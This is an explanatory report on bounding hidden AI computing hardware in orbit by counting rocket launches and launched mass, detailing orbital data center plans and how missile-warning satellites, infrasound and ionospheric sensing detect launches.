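# Launch Detection and Mass-to-Orbit Accounting as a Check on Hidden Computing in Space

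## Why count what is launched into space?

Launch detection and mass-to-orbit accounting could set an upper bound on how much computing hardware a state or company can hide in space. Observers would record every rocket launch, work out the most each rocket could have carried, and subtract whatever has since come down and whatever they can identify in orbit. The remainder is the most undeclared hardware that could be in space. This matters now because several companies and China want to run AI on satellites, and many plans for governing AI depend on knowing where the large computers are.

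An object is in orbit when it moves sideways so fast that, as it falls, the Earth's surface curves away beneath it. In low Earth orbit, which runs from a few hundred to 2,000 km up, that takes about 7 km per second or more. In geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, a satellite stays above one point on the equator. So far only rockets have supplied the speed needed to reach orbit, and most of the mass at liftoff is the rocket's own stages and propellant. The payload is what the rocket carries for use in space, usually one or more satellites. Upmass is the total payload mass launched in a given period.

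Every computer in orbit went up on a rocket, whereas a computer on the ground can reach its destination by truck, ship or plane, and a customs officer may never see it. Launch is therefore a chokepoint, a narrow stage that all of an activity must pass through, so watching or controlling it covers the whole activity.

### Why hidden computers are a concern

Training leading AI models requires very large machines. According to van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, training one model takes several months and tens of megawatts of power, and the power needed grows 2.2-fold each year. By his figures, a one-gigawatt data center holds about 8,000 racks of chips and costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build.

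Equipment on that scale has owners, suppliers and electricity bills, which makes it easier to regulate than software that anyone can copy. Many proposals for AI governance therefore regulate the equipment. A law might require anyone operating a cluster above a certain size to report it. A treaty between rival states might cap the computing power each uses for training, with inspectors visiting the sites. Such rules can be enforced only on machines that the regulator or rival state knows about. A state that signed the treaty but kept an undeclared fleet of chips could go on training or running models outside its limits, and rivals who suspected this would have good reason not to sign.

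Computing is harder to oversee in orbit, partly for legal reasons. Forethought's feasibility study *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) raises the possibility that developers could exploit doubt about whose rules apply to computers in space. It also raises a concern about concentration of power, since cheap orbital computing probably depends on a single launch company, SpaceX, which also runs a leading AI lab. On the ground, outsiders can learn that someone is building a data center from its permits and grid connection. An orbital data center needs no grid connection, and Forethought lists freedom from permitting delays among the attractions of orbit. Inspectors can't drive to a satellite either, as they can to a site on the ground.

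Counting what is launched into space can supplement a search of the sky for hidden computing. A big enough station would be hard to miss. In *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth*, Marcy (2026) calculated that a 5-gigawatt facility would need solar panels about 4 km on a side and would shine 100 times brighter than the brightest stars. However, the largest plans on file are for great numbers of much smaller satellites. Marcy also notes that militaries launch and operate many satellites in secret and that many satellites remain uncatalogued, though he does not estimate how many. Even when telescopes follow a satellite every night, its brightness and orbit give only indirect evidence of its mass and almost none of what is inside.

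### What has flown and what companies plan

An orbital data center is a satellite, or a group of satellites, whose main job is computing. Those flown so far are small and experimental. On October 1, 2026, Google launched the first test satellite of Project Suncatcher, its program to link solar-powered satellites carrying its own AI chips. The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and holds four chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). Its heat pipes and radiators can't remove heat fast enough for continuous work, so Google runs the chips for 15 minutes at a time and then lets them cool. The experiments will last about a year. The satellite has one kilowatt of solar power, about what a household uses (Lemire 2026, *Google's first orbital data center is in orbit*).

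Forethought counted 12 satellites in operation in China's Three-Body Computing Constellation in May 2026 and reported that the constellation had run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A news report that Marcy cites describes the 12 as the first of a planned 2,800. The American startup Starcloud launched a small satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025.

The planned systems are much larger, especially SpaceX's. On January 30, 2026, the company applied to the Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, for permission to operate up to one million data center satellites. In a public notice, the FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX's description of the system as a first step toward a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power. Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical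 Society objected, citing debris, collisions and harm to astronomy. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX based its case on surging demand for AI computing.

On November 25 the FCC approved part of the application, with conditions, and deferred the rest. According to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the full constellation by November 2040. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, gives the same first and last dates. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reports that the authorization leaves open whether SpaceX has to launch all one million. These accounts would be consistent if the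 2040 date limits how long the permission lasts and does not oblige the company to use it. SpaceX must also report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed and taken out of operation.

That approval did not put any satellites into orbit, and EconoTimes found no evidence in the order that any satellite of the constellation, which SpaceX calls Starmind, is operating. So far there is only a design and a supplier. In June 2026, SpaceX revealed the design of its first model, AI1, a 150-kilowatt satellite according to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026). The satellite is designed to be 20 meters tall and 70 meters wide once unfolded, wider than a Boeing 747, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026).

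Most recently, on December 1, Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned with SpaceX for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). The system, Kyber Galaxy, fits 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors into a third of their normal size. The companies intend to launch it on Starmind satellites in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth*). If they keep to that date, the first satellite will fly about six years ahead of the FCC's deadline.

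Other companies have filed plans that are smaller but still enormous by past standards. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, applied in March 2026 to deploy 51,600 satellites for Project Sunrise, and Starcloud has applied to deploy up to 88,000. The FCC was still reviewing other orbital data center proposals when it approved Starmind. Google has published a design for a cluster of 81 satellites flying within about a kilometer of its center.

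The experiments are far smaller in scale than the plans. Matching a one-gigawatt data center on the ground would take about 6,700 satellites with AI1's power, or a million like Google's. In number alone, 6,700 satellites is within SpaceX's experience, since the company already has more than 11,000 in orbit, nearly all of them for its internet service, Starlink.

Whether orbital computing grows that large depends mostly on the price of launch. Forethought estimates that orbital data centers would cost about as much as ground-based ones if the launch price fell to about $100 per kilogram, from roughly $1,500 in early 2026. That fall depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, flying repeatedly with little repair between flights. Forethought therefore expects orbit to hold no meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks it credible that much of the computing capacity companies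 build during the 2030s will go there. Van Berkel concludes that orbit may suit inference, the running of finished models, but is unlikely to be competitive for training the largest models, because laser links between satellites carry far less data than the dense cabling of a data center.

Both studies evaluate orbital computing only as a commercial choice. A government that wanted chips beyond the reach of inspectors might accept a high price, so orbital computing could be useful for evasion well before it is profitable. The weak connections between satellites are harder to fix with money, so a hidden fleet would probably be better at running models trained elsewhere than at training new ones. That would still be a serious evasion if an agreement limits how many AI systems a state may operate, but a lesser one if it covers only training.

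### The argument from launched mass

The case for counting launches rests on three premises:

1. Observers see every launch.
2. They can put a ceiling on the mass that each launch lifted.
3. Nobody makes anything substantial away from Earth.

If all three hold, undeclared hardware in orbit cannot weigh more than the mass that observers have failed to account for. Write L for the most payload that all launches together could have put into orbit, R for the mass that has since returned, burned up in the atmosphere or left for deep space, and I for the mass that observers have identified in orbit. The hidden mass H then satisfies

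H ≤ L − R − I.

If ten rockets have flown and none could lift more than 20 tonnes, at most 200 tonnes went up. If 20 tonnes of that have burned up and observers have identified satellites weighing 150 tonnes, no more than 30 tonnes can be hidden. The true figure may be far lower. If each rocket carried only 17 tonnes, nothing would be hidden, but the calculation would still give a limit of 30 tonnes. For the limit to be safe, the estimate of what went up must err on the high side, and the estimates of what came down and what observers have identified must err on the low side, though each of these allowances loosens the limit.

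If the first premise is wrong because a launch was missed, the limit is false, whereas a generous estimate of mass only makes it less useful. If an eleventh rocket flew unseen, as much as 50 tonnes could be hidden while the account still showed 30. The error could be larger with a bigger rocket. Forethought puts Starship's payload at 150 to 200 tonnes, so one unseen flight of that size could carry several times the 30-tonne limit. The third premise would fail in the same way if a satellite were made from lunar material, because it would never appear in the launch record. For now the premise holds, since the satellites in orbit all came from Earth.

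Mass is worth counting because a chip in orbit needs solar panels for power, radiators to shed heat and a structure to hold them, all of which add weight. Anyone who knows how many kilograms of spacecraft a kilowatt of computing requires can use missing mass to estimate missing computing power. That ratio is disputed, however, and will fall as designs improve.

The limit depends on what counts as an "identified" satellite. Suppose an owner declares a ten-tonne communications satellite and its orbit matches the declaration. If observers subtract its ten tonnes from the total, they also subtract any computers the owner has hidden inside. They could instead refuse to subtract a satellite until an inspection before launch, or some other evidence, had shown what it was. But then every secret military satellite and most commercial ones would stay in the unaccounted total, and the limit might be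 too loose to reassure anybody. Observers can therefore calculate a tight limit by trusting owners' descriptions of their satellites, or a looser one without relying on them.

Neither version shows what a satellite computes. A declared data center in orbit weighs the same whether it answers customers' questions or trains a model that a treaty forbids. A state could comply fully with a count of launched mass and still break an AI agreement using satellites that everyone knew about. Checking what known machines compute is a separate problem, both on the ground and in space.

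No one appears to have worked out this argument for computing, with numbers and error margins, as a way to verify an agreement on AI. An earlier proposal may exist, but the familiar methods for checking such agreements concentrate on tracking chips and inspecting data centers on the ground, not on counting launched mass. Research on orbital data centers has mostly dealt with cost, cooling, networks and effects on the night sky. Most of what a count would need already exists because governments built it for other purposes: satellites that watch for missile attacks, catalogs of orbiting objects that help operators avoid collisions, and licensing systems that protect people near launch sites.

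## How missile-warning satellites see a rocket launch

The first premise of the count, that observers see every launch, rests mainly on missile-warning satellites. Their infrared sensors detect a rocket's plume of hot exhaust. The United States has kept such satellites in orbit since the early 1970s to learn of a nuclear attack within minutes. The US military calls their function overhead persistent infrared (OPIR). A rocket bound for orbit produces the same kind of plume as a missile, so the satellites detect space launches without any change to their design.

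### Why a plume stands out

When a rocket burns kerosene or methane, much of its exhaust is hot water vapor and carbon dioxide. Each kind of molecule can vibrate only in certain ways, so it emits infrared light only in certain ranges of wavelength, called bands. Hot water vapor radiates strongly around 2.7 microns (thousandths of a millimeter). Carbon dioxide also radiates there, but more strongly around 4.3 microns. Practically every rocket that reaches orbit burns fuel containing hydrogen, so its exhaust contains water whatever the design of its engines.

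Reflected sunlight is the main obstacle to seeing the plume from above. In Arms Control Wonk's *SBIRS* (2008), the analyst Geoff Forden pointed out that the plume of a Titan II, an old American missile, would outshine everything else in view for someone standing 100 meters away. But each pixel of a satellite's sensor adds up all the sunlight reflected from a patch of ground, which Forden took to be half a kilometer on a side.

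The atmosphere removes most of this glare. Cool water vapor absorbs the same wavelengths that hot water vapor emits, and most of the atmosphere's water lies in about the lowest 10 km. Sunlight reflected off the ground or a low cloud crosses that moist air on the way down and again on the way up, while light from a plume crosses it at most once. If the air lets through a tenth of the light each way, the satellite receives a hundredth of the sunlight but a tenth of the light from a plume near the ground. Once the rocket has climbed above the moist air, its plume appears at nearly full brightness against a dark Earth.

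The same absorption hides a rocket's first seconds of flight, and thick cloud blocks the light completely. In clear air, some of the plume's light gets through from low altitude because hot gas emits over a slightly wider range of wavelengths than cool gas absorbs. Designers can also add sensors for wavelengths that pass through air, but those sensors pick up more reflected sunlight. According to Arms Control Wonk, the 2.7-micron band worked so well that the Defense Department was for a time reluctant to approve sensors for any other.

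### How much light reaches the satellite

Engineers measure a plume's brightness by its radiant intensity, the power it sends in a given direction, in watts per steradian. A steradian is a unit of solid angle, and a full sphere contains about 12.6 of them. The irradiance, the power that lands on each square meter at the sensor, falls with the square of the distance:

E = I / d²

Here E is the irradiance, I the radiant intensity and d the distance. Suppose that a large rocket radiates one megawatt per steradian in the sensor's band. For a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km away,

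E = 10⁶ / (3.6 × 10⁷)² ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per square meter,

before any loss in the atmosphere. That is less than a billionth of a watt per square meter, yet a telescope with a mirror half a meter across would collect about two billion of the plume's photons every second. A rocket near the edge of the Earth's disk, as the satellite views it, is almost 42,000 km away and delivers about a quarter less light.

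Smaller rockets are dimmer, and their jet power gives a rough idea of how much dimmer. Jet power is the rate at which an engine puts energy into the motion of its exhaust, and it equals half the thrust multiplied by the exhaust speed. SpaceX's Falcon 9 develops about 10.6 gigawatts of it at liftoff. A plume that sent one megawatt per steradian in every direction would radiate 12.6 megawatts in all, or about a tenth of one percent of that jet power. Applying the same fraction to other rockets gives these estimates:

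| Rocket | Liftoff thrust (kilonewtons) | Jet power (gigawatts) | Estimated intensity (kilowatts per steradian) | Irradiance at 36,000 km (watts per square meter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scud-B, a short-range missile | 130 | 0.14 | 14 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Electron, a small orbital launcher | 190 | 0.28 | 27 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Falcon 9 | 7,600 | 10.6 | 1,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Starship | 75,000 | 120 | 11,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁹ |

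Real plumes depart from this scaling. Kerosene soot and the burning aluminum particles in the exhaust of most solid-fuel motors add light, and a plume's brightness varies several-fold during a flight. The differences between rockets are still large enough to remain clear despite these errors. A Falcon 9 should be around 70 times as bright as a Scud, and a Starship more than ten times as bright as a Falcon 9. But Electron, which carries about 300 kg to low Earth orbit, is not much brighter than a Scud.

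These figures also show how much the 2.7-micron band helps. The Sun delivers about 5 watts per square meter in a 0.2-micron-wide slice of the spectrum at that wavelength. Without air, a perfectly white patch of ground half a kilometer on a side would reflect roughly 400 kilowatts per steradian toward the satellite. A Falcon 9 would still stand out, but the patch would be almost 30 times brighter than a Scud. If moist air cuts the reflected sunlight to a hundredth of that, or 4 kilowatts per steradian, a Scud above the moist air would be more than three times brighter than the ground behind it.

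### What the sensor records as the rocket climbs

At an average acceleration of 5 meters per second squared, a heavy launcher takes about a minute to reach 10 km, above most cloud. A Scud has more thrust for its weight and gets there in about 40 seconds. Thick overcast delays detection by about these times, but in clear weather a sensor can detect the plume sooner.

The plume grows brighter at first. Unburned fuel in the exhaust catches fire when it meets oxygen in the air, a process called afterburning. The exhaust also hits the air as it leaves the nozzle, and the shock heats it further. According to Arms Control Wonk, these effects peak at an altitude of about 20 km and can fall off very quickly above that as the oxygen thins out.

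Higher up, the plume dims in a stretch called the trough, partly because there is too little oxygen for afterburning. The rocket is also moving forward about as fast as its exhaust streams backward, so the gas is almost at rest relative to the air and shock heats it less. Forden put the trough at roughly 70 to 90 km in describing the released satellite images, and at 40 to 90 km in his general account. The plume probably starts to fade at about 40 km and is dimmest near the top of the range. Above 90 km it brightens again because the exhaust spreads into very thin air, which compresses it and creates a new shock wave that can reheat the gas almost to the temperature inside the engine.

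One of those images, recorded by an American warning sensor on June 11, 2008, shows a Delta II rocket carrying a NASA gamma-ray telescope to orbit. The trough appears as a dim spot partway along the plume's bright streak.

A large launcher crosses the trough in about a minute and often drops its first stage on the way. The second stage has smaller engines, and on a Falcon 9 it has about a sixth of the jet power of the first stage, but still more than ten times that of a Scud. It burns for about six minutes, high above cloud and water vapor, so a sensor that loses the rocket in the trough has plenty of time to detect it again.

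### From a bright point to a launch report

In a single image, a rocket may look the same as a burning oil well or the sunlit edge of a cloud. Software therefore compares successive images and discards anything that stays in place or changes slowly, which leaves the rocket as an accelerating point. Near the end of its climb, the rocket moves far faster than any fire or cloud, covering about 70 km in ten seconds, or 140 pixels if each pixel is half a kilometer wide.

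The main American system, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), images the whole surface of the Earth every ten seconds, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A Falcon 9 burns its engines for nearly nine minutes on the way to low Earth orbit, so it would appear in about 50 successive images. A Scud missile burns for about one minute, so it would appear in six images at best, and perhaps two under thick cloud.

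One satellite can measure the direction of a plume but not its distance. To find the rocket's position, the software either assumes how quickly a rocket of that type gains height or adds the view from a second satellite, since the two lines of sight cross at the rocket. It can then trace the path back to the ground to estimate the place and time of launch. CSIS reports that each satellite points with an accuracy of 0.05 degrees, or about 30 km on the ground directly below. Operators can reduce this error by checking the direction against stars or landmarks, but even a 30 km error would usually leave only one spaceport as the possible source.

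Identifying a rocket's type takes more information than detecting its launch. Analysts use the rocket's signature, which consists of its plume's brightness over time, its acceleration and the times when it drops a stage. The US military's National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps a catalog of the signatures of missiles and aircraft from around the world. A new type of rocket would match nothing in the catalog, but analysts would still detect its launch.

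SBIRS can also estimate a missile's trajectory, its likely point of impact and its speed at burnout, when the engines stop. Trajectory and speed matter most for counting launches to orbit, because they distinguish an orbital flight from a missile test. An intercontinental missile nearly reaches orbital speed, but its path brings it back down. The brightness and acceleration of the plume also give some indication of the rocket's weight.

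### The satellites in service

The first large American warning system was the Defense Support Program, whose 23 satellites spun so that their telescopes swept across the Earth. About three of the satellites remain and perhaps one still works, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the 35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*.

SBIRS, its successor, provides most of the missile warning today. It has six satellites in geostationary orbit, launched between 2011 and 2022. Each carries one sensor that scans a wide area and another that stares at a chosen region. Operators can direct the two separately, so a satellite can watch a suspicious site closely while still covering the rest of its hemisphere. The designers wanted SBIRS to be three times as sensitive as the Defense Support Program and to look at each place twice as often. They also chose sensors that work at several infrared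 wavelengths and can see close to the ground.

Satellites above the equator see the far north at a shallow angle or not at all. SBIRS therefore includes sensors on other spacecraft in highly elliptical orbits, long loops that keep them over high northern latitudes for hours. CSIS lists two such sensors, from 2006 and 2008, while The Cipher Brief counts four host satellites, probably because it includes later launches. Counting launches requires this northern coverage because Russia has a major spaceport at Plesetsk, at about 63 degrees north.

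Aviation Week's *An Exclusive Look At Sbirs And Its Capabilities* (2015) reported that the cost of SBIRS had more than tripled and that its first satellite went up nine years late. According to CSIS, the estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion for five satellites in 1996 to $18.3 billion for six in 2012. No one is likely to spend that much just to count launches, so the count depends on governments continuing to pay for missile warning. CSIS gives the early satellites' design life as 12 years or more, and the two launched in 2011 and 2013 are already more than 12 years old.

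### Next-Gen OPIR and the low-orbit sensors

The Space Force's direct replacement for SBIRS is Next-Generation OPIR, whose sensors should detect missiles that burn faster and dimmer than older designs. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes two geostationary satellites and two in polar orbit. The plan has shrunk since 2021, when GAO reported that the Space Force intended to launch five satellites, the first in 2025. In April 2026, the trade publication SatNews still listed three geostationary satellites and valued the contract with the builder, Lockheed Martin, at about $8.2 billion.

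The first of these satellites was almost certainly still on the ground in early December 2026. Lockheed Martin finished it in January, four months late. By then, a crowded launch schedule had already delayed the flight to March 2026 at the earliest, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). The satellite was due to fly on United Launch Alliance's (ULA) Vulcan rocket. On February 12, a Vulcan booster malfunctioned during an otherwise successful flight, and ULA grounded the rocket while it investigated. Breaking Defense's *Vulcan grounding could impact multiple Space Force, NRO satellite launches* (2026) listed the warning satellite among the payloads most likely to be affected. In July, GAO gave October 2026 as the earliest launch date.

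Vulcan was still out of service in October. Its next flight was to carry 40 internet satellites for Amazon, according to Spaceflight Now's *United Launch Alliance announces mid-November return to flight for Vulcan rocket* (2026). That flight failed ten minutes into its mission on November 15, Novelly (2026) reported in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*. Aviation Week's *ULA’s Vulcan Rocket Is Grounded For Third Time* described it as the first mission ULA had ever lost. No Vulcan could therefore have carried the warning satellite between February and December.

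SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (October 22, 2026) reports that six launches moved to SpaceX, and the warning satellite may be among them. There is no public sign that it has flown, and a launch tracker, OutRocket's *USSF-57*, lists it for 2027, still on Vulcan. GAO expects the first polar satellite in September 2028 and the second in September 2030.

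The delay matters more for missile defense than for counting launches to orbit. SBIRS already detects plumes far dimmer than a Falcon 9's, and the extra sensitivity of Next-Gen OPIR is meant for harder targets. A long delay would be a problem if the older satellites failed before they were replaced, leaving part of the Earth watched by only one satellite or none.

Those replacements now depend heavily on SpaceX. ULA and SpaceX are the only firms that have flown missions under the Pentagon's main launch program, Novelly reports, and Blue Origin's large rocket has been out of action since it exploded on the pad in May. ULA's Vulcan is grounded, which leaves only SpaceX, the company with the largest plans for computing in orbit. The government would still own and run the sensors, so SpaceX would not control what they record, but its launch schedule would affect how soon the satellites that watch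 its rockets are in place.

The Space Force also plans to spread its sensors over many more satellites in lower orbits. The largest part of this effort is the Tracking Layer, which the Space Development Agency, a branch of the Space Force, is buying for low Earth orbit. A sensor 2,000 km from a plume receives 324 times as much light per square meter as one 36,000 km away. Each satellite covers only a small part of the Earth, however, so the agency needs many of them. It intends to keep every place on Earth within view of more than one satellite at all times. Two views fix a rocket's position in three dimensions without any assumption about its type, and they should give a better measurement of its acceleration.

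The agency buys the satellites in batches called tranches. GAO (2026) describes a plan to award contracts for a new tranche every two years and replace each tranche roughly five years after launch. GAO's July assessment put the first launch of Tranche 1 no earlier than May 2026, 13 months later than originally planned, with a demonstration in January 2027. The agency plans to begin launching Tranche 2 between April and June 2027. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, has ordered two launches for 18 of the Tranche 2 satellites. In December 2025 the agency ordered 72 satellites for Tranche 3, up from a planned 54, because military users wanted more. It aims to start launching them between April and June 2029.

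Another 12 satellites are due in medium orbits, between the low and geostationary ones. The first six have been delayed from September 2026 to May 2027, and GAO expects the other six in February 2028. If the schedules hold, the United States will be able to watch the same launch from four kinds of orbit by the end of the decade. But GAO has found delays in nearly all of these programs, so the full set will more likely arrive some years later.

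### Russian and Chinese satellites

Rivals would be more willing to rely on a launch count if each could check it with its own satellites. Russia and China have some ability to do so, though less is public about their systems. The Soviet Union's Oko satellites followed highly elliptical orbits and viewed American missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of the sunlit Earth. Russia launched six satellites of a successor system, EKS, between 2015 and 2022, and outside trackers doubt that all of them still work. China has placed several satellites in geostationary orbit that Western analysts believe are for missile warning, though China publicly describes them only as technology experiments.

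Russia and China designed their systems mainly to warn of an attack on themselves. Either could therefore have good coverage of American launch sites but much poorer coverage of the southern oceans, which would be a weakness in any agreement that required each party to confirm the number of launches worldwide.

### What the record shows

The best public figures on how much SBIRS detects are more than ten years old. CSIS reports that the Air Force detected and tracked 8,000 infrared events in 2014, or about 22 a day, and more than 7,000 between January and August 2015. Most were not missiles, since the sensors also pick up explosions, fires and plane crashes. Companies and governments now attempt a few hundred orbital launches a year, so even a tenfold increase would add fewer events than the Air Force tracked in 2014.

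The best-documented test in combat came in January 2020, when Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The Space Force confirmed that September that SBIRS had detected more than a dozen of the launches. SatNews credits the system with early warning of hundreds of missile launches in 2024. Many of those were probably part of Russia's strikes on Ukraine and Iran's two attacks on Israel, which involved more than 100 ballistic missiles in April and about 180 in October. Nearly all these missiles were much smaller than a Falcon 9, and in the attacks on Israel many flew at once.

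SBIRS may be able to detect even smaller rockets. CSIS thinks SBIRS data probably helped American intelligence agencies work out who shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 with a Buk, an anti-aircraft missile that weighs less than a tonne. But CSIS is inferring this, because the data are secret. Analysts also went looking for that missile after the event, which is easier than finding one in real time with no reason to look.

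Successes like these do not show how often the sensors miss something. The military publicizes the warnings it gave but has good reason to keep failures secret, since an enemy could exploit them. Launches to orbit are unusually good for measuring the miss rate, because companies broadcast most of them live and announce the exact second of liftoff. The operators could compare the satellites' log with the public list, and after several hundred launches they would have a reliable estimate for large rockets in ordinary conditions. If the sensors detected all of 300 launches, the operators could be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is no more than about one in 100. The estimate would not apply to a launch that someone had tried to hide.

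In the most famous false alarm, on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Oko system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and did not pass it on as an attack. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Arms Control Wonk explains that clouds, ice, trees and even cornfields can act like a mirror when the Sun, the Earth and a satellite line up in the right way. The reflection is far brighter than ordinary scattered sunlight.

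A false alarm of this kind could start a nuclear war, because leaders may have only minutes to respond. In a launch count, it would only take up some of an analyst's time. The count is not needed within minutes, so a supposed launch that puts nothing in orbit can be crossed off a few days later. Observers could therefore set their software to flag fainter and more doubtful signals than a missile-warning crew could tolerate. They would then be less likely to miss a launch, which is the only one of the two errors that makes the count's limit false.

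### Why a launch to orbit is easier to detect than a missile

A rocket can't leave the ground unless its thrust exceeds its weight, which sets a minimum brightness for any launch that carries a useful amount of hardware. Orbital rockets typically deliver 2 to 4 percent of their liftoff weight to low Earth orbit. A one-tonne payload therefore needs a rocket that weighs 25 to 50 tonnes and produces more than 250 to 500 kilonewtons of thrust, about two to four times that of a Scud. The smallest rocket to reach orbit, Japan's SS-520-5, weighed 2.6 tonnes, less than half as much as a Scud, and carried a satellite of about 3 kg in 2018. Using rockets that small to hide the launch of a large computer would take many thousands of flights.

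An orbital rocket also has to burn for much longer. Missile designers shorten the burn to give defenders less time to track the missile, and a short-range missile needs only a modest speed to reach its target. A payload bound for orbit needs more than 7 km per second, and reaching that speed in one minute would subject it to at least 12 times the force of gravity. Most satellites and their chips could be strengthened to survive this, but that would add weight, and the rocket would need a much larger engine, which would make the plume brighter. A slower climb gives the sensors more chances to see the rocket. The last few minutes of an ordinary launch take place above the weather, where clouds cannot hide the plume.

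## Other launch sensors, and launches that could be missed

A state without missile-warning satellites can still look for launches, because rockets make very low-frequency sound, shake the ground near the pad and remove electrons from the upper atmosphere. Researchers have published how often they detect launches by their sound.

### Sound and ground vibration

Infrasound is sound below about 20 hertz, too low for people to hear. Air absorbs so little of it that it can travel thousands of kilometers. The International Monitoring System, built to verify compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, records it with arrays of sensitive barometers. The network has 53 certified infrasound stations of a planned 60 and can detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world, according to *Investigating the relationship between bolide entry angle and apparent direction of infrasound*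 (2025).

The main test of how well the network detects rockets used the 1,001 launches in *Ground-truth Reference Dataset of 1001 Rocket Launches for Space Missions* (Hupe, Pilger and colleagues, 2021). The launches took place between January 2009 and June 2020, and each has a known time, place and rocket type. They include 76 types of rocket and 27 spaceports, two of them platforms in the open sea. The dataset leaves out missile tests and research rockets that don't reach orbit.

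For each launch, the team searched the records of stations within 5,000 km for signals between 0.7 and 2 hertz, a range that avoids most of the noise from ocean waves. A signal counted if its direction and arrival time roughly matched those expected from the launch. Under the looser of two sets of criteria, the direction could be off by up to 40 degrees and the time by up to two hours.

The search found 7,637 signals from up to 733 launches, or 73 percent of those it covered. Of all the launches covered, 38 percent were recorded at only one station, a third at two or more, and under 3 percent at four or more. The team missed the other 27 percent because the rockets had less thrust or the atmosphere did not carry the sound far enough, according to AGU's *Scientists identify distinctive deep infrasound rumbles of space launches (audio)* (2021).

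The 73 percent figure overstates how well the network could detect a secret launch, because the researchers knew when and where to look. Many of the signals also came from later events, such as a spent stage falling back to Earth. The researchers found sound from the start of the flight for only 41 percent of launches. A single station gives only the direction of a sound, so locating the source takes at least two. *Infrasound signatures from powerful rocket launches for space missions* (Pilger and Hupe, 2024) reports that two or more stations recorded the start of the flight in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Sound alone would therefore seldom locate an unknown launch site.

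Wind high in the atmosphere largely determines how far the sound of a launch travels. At about 50 km up, strong winds can bend sound back toward the ground, but only in the direction they blow. A station in Mongolia recorded 206 launches from 14 spaceports, more than any other station. Yet it detected launches from Baikonur in Kazakhstan and Plesetsk in Russia only in winter, when those winds blow east, toward the station.

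An older study, McLaughlin, Gault and Brown, in *Infrasound Detection of Rocket Launches*, gives a formula for explosions that shows how much the wind matters. The pressure P at a distant station varies as

P ∝ W^0.68 × R^−1.36 × 10^(0.019v),

where W is the energy released, R the distance and v the speed of the high-altitude wind toward the station, in meters per second. If a 50-meter-per-second tailwind becomes an equal headwind, the signal falls by a factor of about 80. Moving the station 25 times farther away would have the same effect. In records of 298 launches from Cape Canaveral, the share that stations in New York and New Jersey detected ranged from 10 percent in the worst month to 80 percent in the best.

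Detection also depends on thrust. Between five and eleven stations recorded each of Starship's first five test flights, while only two recorded the last Ariane 5, a much smaller European rocket. Smaller rockets can still produce detectable infrasound. *Identifying rocket launches for space missions using infrasound detections across the IMS* (Pilger, Hupe and Gaebler, 2024) includes small launchers and rockets dropped from aircraft among its cases. Pilger and Hupe planned a new study of 1,500 to 2,000 launches, which should show whether the network's detection rate has improved.

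Seismometers work over much shorter distances. Sound from a rocket pushes the ground down by about a nanometer for each millionth of atmospheric pressure. McLaughlin and colleagues found a Space Shuttle launch in records from a seismometer 97 km away. Weak waves through the ground arrived 15 seconds after liftoff, and the sound arrived after about five minutes. Shock waves from meteors normally show up on seismometers only within a few hundred kilometers, according to *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015). A seismometer could therefore confirm launches at a known spaceport, but it would be little help in detecting a launch from mid-ocean.

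### Holes in the ionosphere

Between about 100 and 1,000 km up, sunlight knocks electrons off atoms and creates a thin electrically charged layer, the ionosphere. Rocket exhaust removes some of those electrons. Water and carbon dioxide molecules in the exhaust take the charge from oxygen ions, and the resulting charged molecules capture free electrons far faster than oxygen ions do. This leaves a hole in the layer along the rocket's path.

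Ordinary satellite-navigation receivers can measure the hole. Free electrons delay a navigation signal, which makes the satellite seem farther away by

d = 40.3 N / f²

meters, where N is the number of electrons above each square meter along the signal's path and f is the frequency in hertz. Because the delay depends on frequency, a receiver that picks up two frequencies from the same satellite can work out N.

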